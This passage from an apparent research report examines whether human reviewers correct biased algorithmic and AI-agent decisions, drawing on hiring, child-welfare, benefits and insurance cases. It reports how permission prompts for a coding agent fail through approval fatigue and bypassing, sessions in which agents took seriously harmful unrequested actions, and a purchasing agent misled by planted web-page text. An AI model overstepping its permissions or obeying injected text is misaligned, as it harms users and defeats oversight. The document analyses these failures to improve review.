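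A fault in an early version of the tool made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The likely reason, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, is that the tool had miscalculated families' past contact with the agency, and workers could look up the correct history in other records.

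*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines racial disparities rather than errors in individual scores. It repeats an earlier analysis with better data from the county, comparing the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. Most families don't want to be investigated, so a higher investigation rate is worse here.

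| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was less than half as large under the workers' decisions as under the tool alone. This was partly because the workers investigated fewer children of both races, but the relative difference also shrank. Black children were 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and 16% more likely under the workers' decisions.

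The first row of the table shows that workers who had the tool decided much as workers had before it arrived, with almost the same gap. They kept the tool from widening the gap, which is valuable, but they hardly reduced the existing gap.

It is also unclear whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the tool's. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, and an investigation can affect that outcome.

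A randomised trial in another US county avoids some of these problems. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of about five child-protection workers consult a risk score for some reported families but not others, with a total sample of 4,681. Chance determined which families got a score, so the two groups should have been alike. When teams had the score, they investigated about as many families overall but made better choices. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the families with a score.

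Here the algorithm seems to have corrected a human bias. Teams working without it investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after accounting for risk factors. When teams had the algorithm, they investigated low-risk Black children significantly less often, at about the same rate as other low-risk children. The gaps between groups in harm to children also fell by half, but those estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

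The workers apparently corrected the algorithm too. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have meant more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. They had to calculate this because the law and practical constraints ruled out a test in which the algorithm decided alone. The score relied on past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. Their notes suggest that the score helped them focus on details it didn't cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

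### Earlier evidence on people and algorithms

Research on courts is less encouraging, although it predates current AI. Grimon and Mills cite studies by Albright and by Angelova and colleagues in which judges who had the final say overruled risk scores in questionable ways. They also cite the Angelova study as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's bias by using extra information. So discretion improved some judges' decisions and worsened others', which an average over all judges would hide.

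A better AI can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters used AI tools of different quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using the higher-quality one. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The experiment measured the quality of recruiters' work, not bias between groups, but a biased AI that is usually right could make reviewers less careful in the same way.

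The broadest summary is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, described in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This happened mainly on tasks that involved making a decision, and the combination did better at creating content. The most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall effect either way.

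Combining people with the AI usually beat either alone when the people were better to begin with, but usually made results worse when the AI was better. The Jobindex recruiters, whose own choices were more balanced than the AI's, fit the first case, and the European professionals fit the second, although one study measured fairness and the other performance. An employer relying on recruiters to correct an agent's bias could therefore start by measuring the recruiters' own selection rates. If those are no more balanced than the agent's, there is little reason to expect an improvement.

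### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave reviewers very different things to work with.

| Study | What reviewers knew that the AI did not | Options beyond the AI's suggestions | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Almost nothing useful | The same five candidates | Nothing outside the experiment |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing | The same two applicants | Payments of a few euros |
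| Kaya and Bogers | Their own understanding of the job | The whole CV database | Whether a person heard about a job |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Correct records, experience | Investigate or not | Whether a family faced an investigation |
| Grimon and Mills | The caller's report, colleagues' views | Investigate or not | Whether a family faced an investigation |

Review worked better in the three field studies, where the stakes were real. But those reviewers also had more information, so either could explain the better results. A laboratory experiment with realistic case files could help separate these explanations, as could a field trial in which some reviewers see only what the AI saw.

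Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation probably depends most on what information they have, since a person who sees only the AI's inputs and its answer has little basis for correcting it.

 

Evidence from a different setting supports this. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could question a chatbot answered more accurately than either people or the chatbot alone. Much of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. This strategy helps only when people can answer questions the model gets wrong, and there are fewer such questions as models improve.

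Being able to search doesn't ensure that people catch an AI's mistakes. In another of their experiments, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. They were checking a claim they had already seen, which can tempt people to look for evidence that supports it. The Jobindex recruiters were looking for other candidates, so they could find someone better without having to decide that the AI was wrong.

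Time and effort also affect whether reviewers correct biased recommendations. The experiment with 2,784 people varied how much work a correction took. At Jobindex, the ratios fluctuated from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters spend less time on each job in busy periods. Someone approving thousands of an agent's rejections would have far less time for each than these recruiters did.

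Reviewers' own biases limit what review can achieve. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but it persisted in others where people had strong preferences. Organisations can add to the problem. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, people generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and few wanted to challenge company guidelines.

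People also have to notice a bias before they can correct it. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which participants relied less on the AI once they noticed it was biased. A bias is much easier to notice when an AI favours one group 75% or 100% of the time than when the difference between groups is small. Recent audits usually found differences of less than three percentage points, which no reviewer could see in a handful of cases.

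It remains untested whether reviewers pass on, shrink or enlarge a bias of the size that current models usually show. The experiments were too small to show this, because with 1,526 scenarios split among six kinds of recommendation, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 4 or 5 points between two of them.

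## What happens to human review when an agent acts thousands of times?

People asked to approve an agent's actions one at a time approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for a whole piece of work.

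Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people were careless. To see how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

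Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that it was about to make the default in place of manual approval. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), and the testers stopped six of the 116 it let through. Using both would therefore have caught 943 (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

The testers worked in a test environment, which limits what these figures show. A bad command could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with something to lose. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the practice it wanted to replace. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes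 changes to live systems.

The company found a similar pattern in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and the two sets of sessions may have involved different users and work.

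All of this evidence concerns dangerous commands. Anthropic built the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, not to compare how an agent treats men and women. The study does not show that people or automated checks catch unfair decisions.

### Fatigue is only part of the problem

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. A recruiter who spent a minute on each of the hiring agent's 9,000 rejections would reach the fiftieth in under an hour.

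However, even the early testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failure came before fatigue could build up. Something other than fatigue may also explain part of the later decline. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

Another explanation is that people often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

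People don't necessarily pay closer attention when they see fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules for the agent in advance, including rules telling it to ask before certain actions. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than people using the other designs, but approved more of them. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went through under these rules.

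Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. The study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people can also approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness in statements that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites.

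Many users respond by turning off some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes people's skills as well as tiring them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. A recruiter who has only approved an agent's rejections for two years may have become worse at judging CVs. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train later models on these weakened reviewers' responses. Theirs is a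 position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it gives a reason to expect this decline in people who supervise agents but doesn't measure how large it is.

### Why careful reading can still miss the bias

Suppose the reviewer never tires and reads every file. The agent considers 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, and it invites 20 of the men and 16 of the women. At the men's rate it would still have rejected 80 women, so the bias accounts for only four of the 84 rejections, and nothing in the files marks those four. They are probably borderline candidates, for whom a reviewer can easily find a plausible reason to say no.

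Bias is even harder to detect for a reviewer who sees only the rejections. When the hiring agent from the first section invites 580 of 5,000 men and 420 of 5,000 women, it rejects 4,420 men and 4,580 women. Women make up 50.9% of the rejections, which looks balanced, although the selection-rate ratio is 0.72.

Case review looks at one decision at a time. It can catch a misread qualification, an openly discriminatory reason or a score based on the wrong records, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County did. A difference in selection rates shows up only in aggregate review, which looks at the pattern over many decisions.

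How many decisions that takes depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the true selection rates are 20% and 16%, a ratio of 0.8. The usual calculation allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Those two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates, the number of cases needed in each group is

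*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom line is the square of the gap. With 20% and 16%, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.0016 = 1,443

or about 1,450 cases per group. The table shows the result for other rates, along with the time it would take to read the files of both groups at one minute each.

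| Selection rates | Ratio | Cases needed per group | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 0.50 | 200 | 7 hours |
| 20% and 16% | 0.80 | 1,450 | 48 hours |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,200 | 107 hours |
| 20% and 18% | 0.90 | 6,000 | 200 hours |
| 20% and 19% | 0.95 | 24,600 | 820 hours |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases. Recent audits mostly found differences under three percentage points, so the lower rows are closer to what a company should expect from a current model.

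A single reviewer is unlikely to notice gaps like these from memory. Dividing the work among ten reviewers makes the gaps even harder to notice, because each reviewer sees only a tenth of the agent's actions.

A large number of decisions wears out a reviewer who checks individual cases, but it makes aggregate review easier. The hiring agent passes 1,450 cases per group in its first round, and a computer can count its decisions in a moment. A company can learn from the count that there is a gap to explain, but not whether relevant qualifications explain it.

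### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual review, but the officials who reviewed them could not check why they had received a particular file. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the fullest description of the model. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. It used several dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

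Not being Dutch raised the risk score, although the tax authority said it could not produce a high score by itself. Nationality was also a poor guide to who was entitled to the benefit, because foreigners living in the country lawfully could claim it and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirmed from documents that the model used nationality from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had done so since 2013. The regulator later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

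Officials received the applications with the highest scores, by one account the top 100 each month. They could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax authority confirmed that officials did not know why the system had selected a case. An official who found a missing signature in a foreign parent's file could not tell how many Dutch parents had made the same mistake, because the model had sent fewer Dutch parents' files for checking.

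The tax authority also misinformed the regulator, telling it in July 2017 that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits department admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

Selection could harm parents before anyone opened their file. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it immediately stopped their payments. Officials could then label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor, and a missing signature was enough for the authority to demand back everything it had paid. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud.

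By December 31, 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied as victims of the wider affair, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). That figure does not measure how many people the model discriminated against. Amnesty International blames harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and ignored warnings as well as the model. The count could also be too high. The ministry's July letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), responds to questions about press reports of possible overcompensation.

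The compensation process shows how much the depth of a review can matter. About 14,740 of the recognised parents, a third of the total, did not qualify at a first check but did after a fuller assessment, in which officials had more time and information and heard the parent's account.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

At Cigna, a US health insurer, the reported problem was a lack of time. The company used an algorithm called PxDx to process claims, and its doctors were responsible for the denials. According to *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* (Becker's), the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

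Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a lawsuit alleging that one Cigna medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. ProPublica and the law firm behind the suit concluded that doctors must have been confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk. Around 80% of appealed denials were overturned, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all denials was probably lower. Cigna says the press has "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool for speeding up payments to doctors.

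The courts have not decided who is right, but on March 31, 2025, a federal court in California allowed a class action against Cigna to proceed, as NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports. Courthouse News reports that the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) go forward because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs but allowed them to try again.

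None of these reports compares how different groups of patients fared, so the case is evidence of hurried review but not of group bias. But if the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors would have had no chance of noticing a bias.

### Newer cases

Governments still use similar systems. A June report on automated risk profiling by Amnesty International (2026) covers uses including benefit fraud investigations in Denmark and residence permits in France. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that the benefits ministry was extending its use of algorithmic tools even though the ministry's own assessments had found them "riddled with bias". This is a campaigner's summary, and it omits how large the differences were and what the ministry's reviewers did about them.

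These are mostly scoring systems, not language-model agents. There seems to be no case yet, documented as well as the Dutch one, of a language-model agent making biased decisions that people nominally approved. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because outsiders rarely get the data they would need to show it. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, needed public records requests and months of negotiations to obtain the model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. They could then test the model as a whole and show that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups, which they could not have learned from reading individual welfare files.

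### Do fewer approvals mean less oversight?

Anthropic responds to worries about approval by arguing that people can supervise an agent in other ways. In its February study, experienced users approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The fact that users rejected 39% of plans partly supports this. People do push back when a question seems worth their attention, although rejecting a plan may only mean they wanted something done differently.

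The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading of the February data, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often but still let about 91% of turns run to the end.

Why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. So at most about half of the interruptions appear to be users catching a problem, and many of those may have been about speed or missing information. A recruiter might interrupt a hiring agent over a wrong job title or a clumsy email without seeing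 its selection rates.

It is also unclear why experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. In February, Anthropic said the gradual change suggested growing trust. In August, it argued that many users were approving prompts by reflex, so some may have switched the prompts off because they had already stopped reading them. The usage figures can't distinguish between these two motives. Since August 14, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so a lack of manual approvals is now even weaker evidence of what a user wants.

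Agents can also stop and ask for help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure what its user wants. But a hiring agent can score women slightly too low without being unsure about any of them, so it may have no reason to ask.

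## Which actions should wait for a person, and how should the review work?

An agent's action should wait for a person if a mistake would seriously harm someone, be hard to undo and probably go unnoticed. For the hiring agent, that means rejecting applicants and deleting their files. Reviewers who read every rejection would need months and still miss most group bias, which shows only across many decisions. A company can get more from the same reviewers if it holds the rejections as a batch, compares the results for each group and has people read a well-chosen part of the files.

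### Which steps to hold

The table applies five criteria to the agent's steps.

| | Sorting | Inviting | Rejecting | Deleting a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a mistake | Low, unless nobody reads past the top | Low, a wasted interview | High, a lost chance of a job | High if the applicant complains |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes | Mostly | Only until it fills the places | No |
| Legal effect | Little by itself | Little | Likely | May destroy evidence |
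| People affected per round | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Would anyone notice later? | Rarely | Usually, at the interview | Rarely | Rarely |
| Hold it? | No, but count who reaches the top | No | Yes, as a batch | Yes, until the time for appeals has passed |

When deciding which actions should wait for a person, it is easy to forget to ask whether anyone would notice a mistake. Interviews already act as a check on the agent's invitations, because the interviewer soon finds out if an applicant is unsuitable. Rejections have no such check, so the company never learns when the agent has turned away a suitable applicant.

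Holding rejections as a batch means the agent scores everyone and prepares the emails but doesn't send them. The company compares selection rates, has people read some of the files, and sends the emails a few days later. This avoids the main weakness of checking a sample after the emails go out, which is that the harm has already happened.

The number of people affected matters because an agent can repeat one mistake many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an invented example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Text on a supplier's web page misleads the agent, and it overpays by 20% on forty orders, all within the limit, before the monthly review. A hiring agent could similarly need a cap on how many people it rejects before someone looks at the results.

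The book also has a formula for how much to review. Let *a* be the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* a measure of how much unreviewed mistakes compound. The average cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

When *h* is smaller than *c*, the cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), or at *a* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose a review costs $3 and *β* is 1.5. If the expected harm is $0.90, the agent should act alone in 78% of cases. If the expected harm is $2.40, the share falls to 8%, and at $3 or more a person should review everything. The book holds decisions with legal effect on a person for human review, whatever the cost.

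Nobody has estimated these values for a real agent, as the book acknowledges. The formula also holds only if reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only a share *q*, and mistakes don't compound, a review pays for itself only when *q* × *h* is greater than *c*. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the expected harm would have to be more than seven times the cost of the review. The company also pays for the review while the applicant bears most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will review too little.

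### A review budget

Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 rejected applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires, which a database can confirm. The other 8,000 rejections depend on the agent's judgement. At five minutes each, reading them takes

8,000 × 5 / 60 = 667 hours

or nearly 17 full working weeks for one person. The table compares this with a more selective plan.

| What people read | Files | Minutes each | Hours |
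|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,000 rejections | 8,000 | 5 | 667 |
| A random sample of them | 400 | 5 | 33 |
| Everyone within two points of the cut-off | 700 | 5 | 58 |
| All appeals, if 3% appeal | 240 | 15 | 60 |

The sample, the borderline cases and the appeals together take about 152 hours, less than a quarter of the time for reading everything.

The random sample shows how often the agent gets individual cases wrong. If 5% of the rejections are mistakes and reviewers recognise every one in the sample, they will find about 20, and the company can estimate that the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. But about 380 other people will still be wrongly rejected. The sample can also miss a rare fault. If the agent misreads a foreign qualification and wrongly rejects 20 people, there is a 36% chance that none of them is in the sample.

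A sample of 400 is also too small to compare groups. To detect a difference between mistaken rejection rates of 5% for women and 3% for men, reviewers would have to read about 1,500 files from each group. Comparing selection rates takes far less work.

A small bias changes decisions in borderline cases. In the earlier example, the agent scored women two points too low, so any woman who lost an invitation because of that penalty scored less than two points below the cut-off. About 174 women and 221 men are in that band, so reviewers can cover everyone the penalty excluded by reading about 400 rejections. (The other 300 borderline files belong to people who narrowly got an invitation.) Reviewers couldn't detect the penalty from the files alone, so they would need the selection rates to know to look for it. If they read only borderline files, they would also miss a strong applicant whose score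 was far too low because the agent misread a career break.

Appeals can bring in facts that the file doesn't contain, but only from people who know they can appeal and think it worthwhile. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a right to appeal puts the burden on people after the harm has happened, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use it. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects equal numbers of men and women, and the men appeal twice as often. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the gap in invitations will grow.

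### What goes wrong when people see only some cases

A reviewer who reads only rejections knows the agent's decision before opening the file. They also never see the weak applicants the agent favoured, each of whom took an interview slot from someone else.

Reviewers may also be less willing to challenge a harsh decision when it comes from a machine. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes a June 2026 experiment in which 1,339 teachers saw a wrong grade that supposedly came from either a colleague or an algorithm. Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less often when they thought an algorithm was responsible, but the supposed source made no measurable difference for overly generous grades. A company can avoid these problems by mixing invited and rejected applicants in the sample and hiding the agent's decisions from reviewers.

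Another option is to let the agent decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested the first half of this idea on five sets of photos, X-rays and texts. The models gave no answer when their confidence fell below a threshold. Average accuracy rose in all five sets, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose less than for the others or even fell.

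In one task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it skipped the least certain half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. The worst-served group's error rate went from 1.5 times the next group's to five times. In a task about hair colour in photos, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model skipped more cases.

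This happens when a model relies on a clue that is usually right but misleads it about one group. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment. A hiring agent that takes unbroken employment as a sign of quality might confidently reject a parent who took three years off, so it would never refer the case to a person.

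Jones and colleagues explain the results with a quantity called the margin. It equals the model's confidence when the answer is right, and minus the confidence when the answer is wrong. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a group's cases with a margin below *x*. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least *τ*, its accuracy on those cases is

(1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (1 − *F*(*τ*) + *F*(−*τ*))

The numerator is the share of confident right answers, and the denominator is that share plus the share of confident wrong answers. Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refers every case where its confidence is below 1 to a person.

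| Group's average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the cases the model keeps | Share of cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for margins like these, referral raises the model's accuracy on a group if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

The experiment tested older classifiers, not agents, and no people decided the referred cases. If people decide those cases well, a group with more referrals could benefit. Training the models to do well on their weakest group largely removed the problem, but it required knowing each example's group during training. A simpler precaution is to include some of the agent's most confident decisions in the random sample and compare their error rates across groups.

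### Helping reviewers judge for themselves

The most promising change is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *Judge first, then ask* (March 2026) reanalyzes ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as medical diagnosis and criminal-risk assessment. It compares the usual arrangement, in which people accept or reject the AI's recommendation, with one in which the person and the AI answer separately and someone looks again only where they disagree. The second arrangement gave better results in all ten datasets.

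The reanalysis looked at the quality of decisions, not gaps between groups. Judging first protects reviewers from the agent's bias but not from their own, and the European recruiters and bankers showed preferences even without an AI. Judging first also takes longer than approving a recommendation, so it suits the 400 sampled files better than all 8,000.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin) reports three experiments in which people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation followed bad advice less often but also rejected more good advice. A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that people who had been told about possible errors picked up less of the AI's bias.

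Planted test cases show whether reviewers are paying attention. The EDPS describes software that adds fictional weapons to airport X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. A company could plant 20 clearly mistaken rejections among the 400 sampled files. If reviewers catch 12 of the 20 (60%) and also find 12 real mistakes, the sample probably contains about 20 real mistakes. Real mistakes are often less obvious than planted ones, so the true number could be higher.

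Planted cases can also test the reviewers for bias. The company can show some reviewers a mistaken rejection under a man's name and show others the same rejection under a woman's name, then compare how often each group overturns it.

The 2025 trial with 2,784 participants tested whether effort, money and first impressions affect how well people check an AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had each person check ten suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they could control the errors. They varied three things independently:

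- whether people who marked a figure as wrong had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which had errors. People who had to enter the right figure missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and they were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). This advantage disappeared in an analysis that accounted for differences between participants. The bonus and the early errors made no clear difference.

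Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate but raised more false alarms. People caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A biased rejection is closer to the second kind of error because it can look correct on the page.

The trial was about emissions data, but its result on effort also applies to a common safeguard. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval before a worker may overrule an algorithm. This can prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than overruling. For the sampled files, a company could ask reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree.

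Reviewers also need time and real authority. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could officially change the category, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

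Frequent overrides don't prove that review is good, either. Green cites studies in which US judges overruled risk scores mainly to detain more people, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A company should therefore record overrides by group. Suppose reviewers overturn 30 of the 221 borderline rejections of men and 12 of the 174 of women. Each override may be reasonable, but together they lower the selection-rate ratio from 0.70 to 0.69.

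People can also review the rules in the agent's plan before it starts. Claude Code users pushed back far more often on plans than on single actions. A recruiter who sees the rule "reject anyone with a gap of more than a year" can ask how it would affect parents before the agent applies it. But a model may also penalise such gaps without a written rule, and someone reviewing the plan would miss that.

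### A trial of fairness explanations

Another idea is to show reviewers how biased the AI is while they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people in the US, half Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole. The profiles came from real criminal records, but the researchers changed race and sex so that the groups had equivalent records.

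Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers. They measured how much each person's accuracy differed between groups, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
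|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (percentage points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, and the gaps were significantly smaller with the chart than when people decided alone. But people also made four times as many decisions with the chart. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often judge one group more accurately by luck. The last row shows the average gap for a person who is right 60% of the time about both groups. The reported gaps are no larger than that, so the whole decline could come from the increase in the number of decisions.

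The close match with the last row suggests that the different numbers of decisions mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that they wouldn't. A better test would give people the same number of decisions each time and use an AI with a real bias.

The charts also didn't clearly make people less likely to follow the AI. Participants agreed with it 59% of the time without charts and 57% with them, which is not a significant difference. They rated the system with charts as harder to use, scoring it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the version with recommendations alone.

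### Can human review make a flawed system look safe?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that 20 restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 relied on human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

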